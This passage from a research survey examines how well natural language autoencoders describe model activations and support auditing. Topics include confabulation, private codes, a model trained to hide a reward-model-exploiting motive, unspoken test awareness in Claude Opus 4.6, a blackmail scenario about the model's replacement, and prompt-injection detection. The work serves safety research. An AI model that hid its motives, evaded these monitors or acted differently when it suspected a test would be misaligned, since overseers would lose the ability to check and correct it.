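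| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduces confabulation mainly by keeping it from rising during training. Confabulation stays near or falls below its level after the warm start, so most claims are still unsupported.

The reason the method works is less clear. The four-vector example explains why a true statement can go unrewarded, but not why training would reward a false one. Flow-NLA also favours any text that helps predict the vector, true or not. It differs from an ordinary NLA in other ways too, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

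A more direct remedy would be to reward the verbalizer for true descriptions. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post with preliminary results, adds a fact-checking reward to the usual one and reports more truthful descriptions. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text this way because it would draw descriptions away from what can be learned from the activation alone. The verbalizer might get better at recovering the input without the descriptions becoming more informative about the model.

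### Private codes

A false claim can help a reconstructor that has learned what the claim stands for, so a private code can look like ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Reordering the points, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information.

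This is good evidence that the NLAs' word choice and word order carry little hidden information, but it doesn't rule out a code based on meanings. If "Portuguese" regularly stood for "Latin American", a French translation would preserve both the code and the mistake.

One can test for such a code by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï did this with Anthropic's NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using the reconstructors to help pick out a true account of a conversation from several altered ones. Gemma's reconstructor used the Qwen NLA's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own did, so there was no sign of a private code. With the Gemma NLA's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points when the true account had its original wording, but did worse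 than Qwen's when the account was paraphrased. The Gemma NLA may therefore have some private conventions, but their effect is inconsistent.

Codes do appear in a much simpler setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in a template, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs with ordinary training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false words. A separately trained reconstructor relied on those words in 8% to 23% of cases instead of 53% to 89%, but still used the true ones. This shows that ordinary reconstruction training can produce codes without any incentive to hide information, though not that Anthropic's NLAs use them.

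### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a description free of codes and factual errors about the text may fail to explain the activation. They imagine an NLA description saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for reconstruction, while the second is an account of what the state does. Replacing that account with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would worsen the reconstruction only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt vector, so the score doesn't depend on whether the account is true.

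They interpret Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. False claims helped the reconstructor more when they were related to the text, which suggests that reconstruction improves with closeness to the right topic. True claims about the text help most because they are usually the closest. The test covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims of purpose or belief.

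The best reply is that claims about what a state does can affect the reconstruction, and researchers can then test them, as in the experiment where changing "rewarded" to "penalized" led Opus to give more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They suggest routinely editing claims about a state's role and, if the reconstruction changes, using the difference to steer the model and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They would also have NLAs report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and mark untested claims about its role as hypotheses. Anthropic already treats NLA descriptions as a source of hypotheses, although its public announcement described the method as one that "speaks for itself".

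Denamganaï makes a related argument mathematically. Suppose σ is a rule that replaces every possible description with a different one, without ever giving two descriptions the same replacement. It might swap "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere. The verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the rule before it starts:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt vector and the FVE are unchanged, but a person who reads σ(z) as ordinary English will believe the wrong things. Even a perfect FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly.

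The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an NLA. The warm start and the penalty for departing from it both favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï notes that good reconstruction and readable descriptions may still go together in practice. To find out, Denamganaï took about 95 real conversations for each of the Qwen and Gemma NLAs. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then up to eight false versions of each account that changed one or two claims. A judge model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

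The judge can sometimes spot the altered accounts without a relevant description, so it also took the test with a description from a different conversation, as a baseline. The right description closed 12% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to 100% of the gap. The descriptions were much more useful when the false accounts came from other conversations. In that test, the judge ranked the true account above 86% of the others for Qwen. The descriptions are therefore good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but poor for telling a true account from a similar false one.

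This may be because a single vector doesn't contain the details that distinguish the accounts. A simple probe on the same Qwen vectors closed only 17% of the distance, and 5% when the true account was paraphrased. Dingeto also found that specific facts were largely missing from the vectors. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by Anthropic's Qwen NLA, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The share of claims with support in the vectors is probably higher, because this kind of test often misses information that is there, but the NLA's good reconstructions seem to depend mostly on the general subject. The verbalizer still supplies details that it can't recover from the vector, instead of leaving them out.

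Denamganaï also found that the NLA's descriptions left out information about why a model had given its answer, even though the activation vector contained it. The Qwen and Gemma models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so Denamganaï ran the models without the hint to tell them apart. A linear probe could tell the two cases apart from the activation vector. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them had little success telling the cases apart.

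### Training the target model to be easier to read

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during its own training. They read the activations at one layer and predict content that the researchers have chosen in advance, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. The model learns to minimise

language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss

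so it has an incentive to keep the chosen content where a simple probe can find it. The constant w sets how much this matters compared with predicting text. The predictors could develop a private arrangement with the model, so Dingeto tests the result with new probes that took no part in the training.

Two alternatives failed. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions removed information that probes could previously read. Fixed probes became almost useless within 1,500 steps of further model training.

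In the template setting, new NLAs trained with RECAP described the chosen content correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. With 64 chosen words, a new probe detected whether a word had occurred with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The increase in language-modelling loss was indistinguishable from zero with 64 words but substantial with 512. Of the NLA statements for this model that one of the chosen words had occurred, 44% were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP.

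The NLA was still wrong more often than right, so the probe is the more reliable way to read the model. The probe can also check the NLA. Dingeto had a program replace true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that harmed the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for a false word, but the probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than guessing.

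RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. It also doesn't show that the model uses the content it stores; in one test, altering that content hardly changed the model's behaviour. The most serious limitation is that RECAP helps only with content someone chose beforehand. For other words, the probe was no better with RECAP than without it. This matters because much of the appeal of an NLA is that it might mention something nobody had thought to look for.

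## Whether the descriptions help to predict and audit a model

To test whether such descriptions are still useful, researchers hide something in a model and see whether the descriptions help an auditor find it, or they measure whether the descriptions improve predictions of the model's behaviour. So far, verbalizers have helped auditors find planted secrets but have not improved predictions of ordinary behaviour.

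### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers, and this version of Haiku tries to exploit the reward model's supposed flaws. The earlier researchers first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate and answers lower for advising a visit to the doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

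The auditing agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier research on this Haiku model. It could talk to the target and, depending on the version of the game, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the target knows about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and a list of odd habits was not enough.

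According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. Their features covered single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects them.

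Agents with an NLA still lost at least 85% of these games, and they did not find significantly more of the odd habits. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. But agents that could search only the first-stage data did well without it, because they found the fictional paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

Neither the NLA nor the sparse autoencoder had the fictional documents in its own training data, but the NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the target, which had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out what the copy had already learned from the documents. If so, the verbalizer may have taken the idea of reward-model bias from its own weights, not from the activation. An auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned can accept this, but the NLA's success is then weak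 evidence that the target was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

The result also depended on the layer. The NLA read a layer just before the target's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, Anthropic's usual choice, mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

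### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, so developers want to know when a model detects a possible test. They usually check its written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, but these can become rarer even if detection does not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

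Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

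To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had the NLA describe them. A grader model looked for descriptions that referred to a test or benchmark, and a transcript counted as aware if it had at least one. The grader had to ignore descriptions that merely mentioned exam-like content. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

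By this measure, 10 of 16 evaluations had signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned being tested. The rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. It was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website and 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) for coding sessions inside Anthropic. Both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for such sessions could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation may not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

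Nobody can observe what Opus believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed something that should affect the belief:

- They compared evaluations with real use, as above.
- They added a direction to Opus's activations that they had derived from prompts saying it was being tested. Awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction.
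- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often Opus believes it is being tested. The measure can be too high because a single description that mentions a test is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 10% of transcripts would count as aware with 10 tokens each and about 39% with 50. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than Opus openly stated, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand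 tokens long. But even tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that the checks do not show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness fit this reading, such as one for SWE-bench that said the text matched the benchmark's task format. Opus might recognise a format without concluding that its behaviour has no real consequences, which is the conclusion that could make a safety test misleading.

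A researcher could also ask Opus afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because asking can prompt the model to weigh clues it had not put together earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. They do not claim that the NLA is better than a probe.

In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* introduced a model that makes such measurements easier to check. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol almost disappears when the model is told in the system prompt that the conversation is not a test, and becomes much more common on most datasets when it is told that the conversation is a test. On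 a set of harmful requests, the symbol rose from 5% to 94% of answers.

Researchers used the symbol as a label for each answer and tried to predict it from the activations before it, using linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words), and activation oracles. All three were built on the original Qwen, so they had no information about what the symbol means. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) of the best version of each method just before the model starts to reason.

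| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method works reliably on all four sets, even though these are the best of many versions. The puzzle scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt is almost enough to predict whether the symbol will appear. NLAs were not part of the comparison. The model is also a narrow stand-in for real suspicion, since it writes the symbol mainly in response to exam-like questions. It does so in nearly all its answers to one multiple-choice benchmark, but almost never in tests where it acts as an agent, which are closer to the blackmail scenario.

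### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, turned to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, published in August, finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

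Here random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was usually 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the number of responses with this mistake fell from 26 to 1 out of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

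1. The target model answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that can detect it in a single response.
3. An agent makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, the target answers 30 more times, and another model applies the question to every response.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

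Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the explanations, which may be partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to try those edits.

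For each claim, a predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had either no tools or up to five uses of one tool. Depending on the tool, it could question an activation oracle, get NLA descriptions of up to 32 tokens at a time, or see the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

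| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma with two to ten uses of each tool. On short conversations, even NLA descriptions of every token did not help. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still did not help.

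The main problem seems to be that the tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. The NLA descriptions that Opus chose to read stated the cause for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what was already clear from the conversation. Adding them to Opus's own predictions raised the AUC by 0.001.

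The tools did change Opus's predictions, usually towards saying that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Opus seems to have treated missing evidence as evidence that the edit didn't matter. This led to a correct prediction when Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma took this problem into account, and Opus correctly predicted that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in ordinary language would have no effect.

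The same reasoning failed when Gemma had to introduce a story about a television actor who "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma wrote about secret charity work, but not when "crew" was changed to "fans". The description of the token "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so Opus wrongly predicted that the change would make no difference.

Descriptions can also point to the wrong cause. In one conversation, Gemma used a tool to look up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. Opus therefore predicted that changing the default would not matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

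CHIVE has limits as a test of the tools. Anyone who can run the target can make the edit and observe the result, so predicting it has no practical value in itself. The tools matter most for questions that can't be answered by making an edit, such as whether unspoken suspicion changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let predictors alter the target's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against methods such as editing an NLA description and observing the effect. A verbalizer that confabulates less might do better, but sparse autoencoders, which don't invent details in this way, didn't help either.

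Training on past experiments worked better. After training on about 37,000 examples of such claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. A Llama model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so Qwen had apparently learned general patterns in its behaviour rather than how to inspect its own state.

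### Why planted secrets are easier to find

Secret words are easier to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can look for the same kind of clue in the Haiku model from Anthropic's auditing game, such as a reference to biases in reward models when the conversation is about an omelette recipe.

The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, as with the names "max" and "min", so a description that mentions these names gives the auditor no new information. The auditor needs to know which part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the tools almost never identify it. The activations may not contain this information, in which case researchers would need to trace the computation itself, as attribution graphs do. Alternatively, the activations may contain it but the tools may be unable to find it.

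*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports a similar limit. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from an NLA's description whether the square caused the mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. The judge's scores improved early in NLA training but not after that. They also did not improve with changes that helped on most other tests, such as giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. The researchers think the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the square.

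NLAs did better at revealing facts that Qwen had picked up but could not report. Qwen was better at naming an essay writer's native language when it read only NLA descriptions of activations from the essay than when it read the essay itself. The same was true of when a book was written and of a blogger's age group. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader can sometimes replace the NLA. With longer training, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written even as reconstruction continued to improve, possibly because other details helped more with reconstruction.

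NLAs can also suggest explanations to test. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA added in such cases. They described the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, two models that predate the NLA research, and asked for likely causes. In every case, both models named the cause the NLA had suggested among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test may be too easy, because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. The results still suggest that auditors need more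 help choosing between explanations than thinking of them, and CHIVE found no benefit from using the tools to choose.

### Reading the difference between two models

If fine-tuning leaves something unusual in a model's activations, subtracting the original model's activations should make it easier to see. But an NLA learns from complete activation vectors, so it might not describe the difference between two of them well. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. They took the vector for one word, subtracted a second and added a third, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected answer is "queen". At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the NLAs' descriptions contained the expected answer, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

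The researchers then compared four models with 20 fine-tuned copies of each, every copy keeping a different secret word. The prompts gave no hint of the secret. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt or the markers around it. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need to think of a revealing question or wait for a reply.

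Broader changes were harder to describe. As in the earlier tests of activation oracles, an agent used each method's output to guess what kind of bad advice three copies of Qwen2.5-7B had learned from, and a grader scored its report from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens combines Patchscopes with a lens and steering, and needs no training.

| Method | Finance | Medicine | Sport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
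| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Five questions to each model, no activations | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than simple questioning but worse than the other two methods on average. Its descriptions usually began with the type of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance or medicine only briefly. The agent treated the repeated remarks about format as the important part. An NLA learns to write about format from Claude's summaries, and this can make the information an auditor wants harder to find.

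Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two NLAs further, with a bonus for naming the secret word from a difference vector. On copies that took no part in this training, the share of the Qwen NLA's descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The Gemma-3-12B NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus also made the Qwen NLA less likely to mention that the model was hiding something. An auditor who doesn't know that there is a secret might need that information more than the word.

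The approach works only if the fine-tuned copy is still similar to the original. Extensive further training on code had changed Qwen2.5-Coder so much that the original NLA was no longer usable.

### Choosing which tokens to read

Auditors who can't run an NLA on every token have often used evenly spaced tokens or only the last token before an answer. In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better way to choose tokens by generating 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take over the model. The other two contained lies and secret words. A judge model labeled each description by whether it was about the relevant threat.

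In one of the prompt-injection collections, tokens inside the injected instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to have a relevant description as tokens outside it. To find such tokens without running the NLA on every token, the researchers tried 13 signals from the target model's computation, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token or how much its activations changed between tokens. They compared these signals with a simple statistical model that used only a token's place in the conversation, for example whether it belonged to the user's message or to the markers before the reply.

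The simple model ranked tokens better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of collection and target model. The table shows how often auditors found at least one relevant description by reading 5% of the tokens, as a percentage of how often they would have found one by reading everything.

| Collection | Chosen by place in the conversation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% |
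| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust (attacks written by people) | 100% | 100% |

Tensor Trust was easy because most of its tokens had relevant descriptions anyway. For the collection of lies, where the evidence was spread over the whole conversation, the simple model's figure was only 81.3%.

Requiring only one relevant description sets a low standard, because claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. When Torrielli and colleagues required three, the figure for secret words fell from 95.8% to 56.8%. The judge also checked only whether a description was about the threat, not whether it was true.

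The simple model learned from labelled transcripts of the same kind, in which the threat always appears in much the same place. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have no such labels. The transcripts were also short, typically 74 to 264 tokens depending on the collection, so reading 5% of one meant reading roughly 4 to 13 tokens. Real audits can involve many thousands of tokens.

Auditors could also average the activations over a stretch of text and have the NLA describe the average. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on secret words and on clerical tasks in which Qwen3-8B invented a record because a tool was broken. Evidence of a secret word was strongest at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over longer stretches diluted it. Signs in the activations that the record was invented appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging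 made them easier to find until the stretch became longer than the passage.
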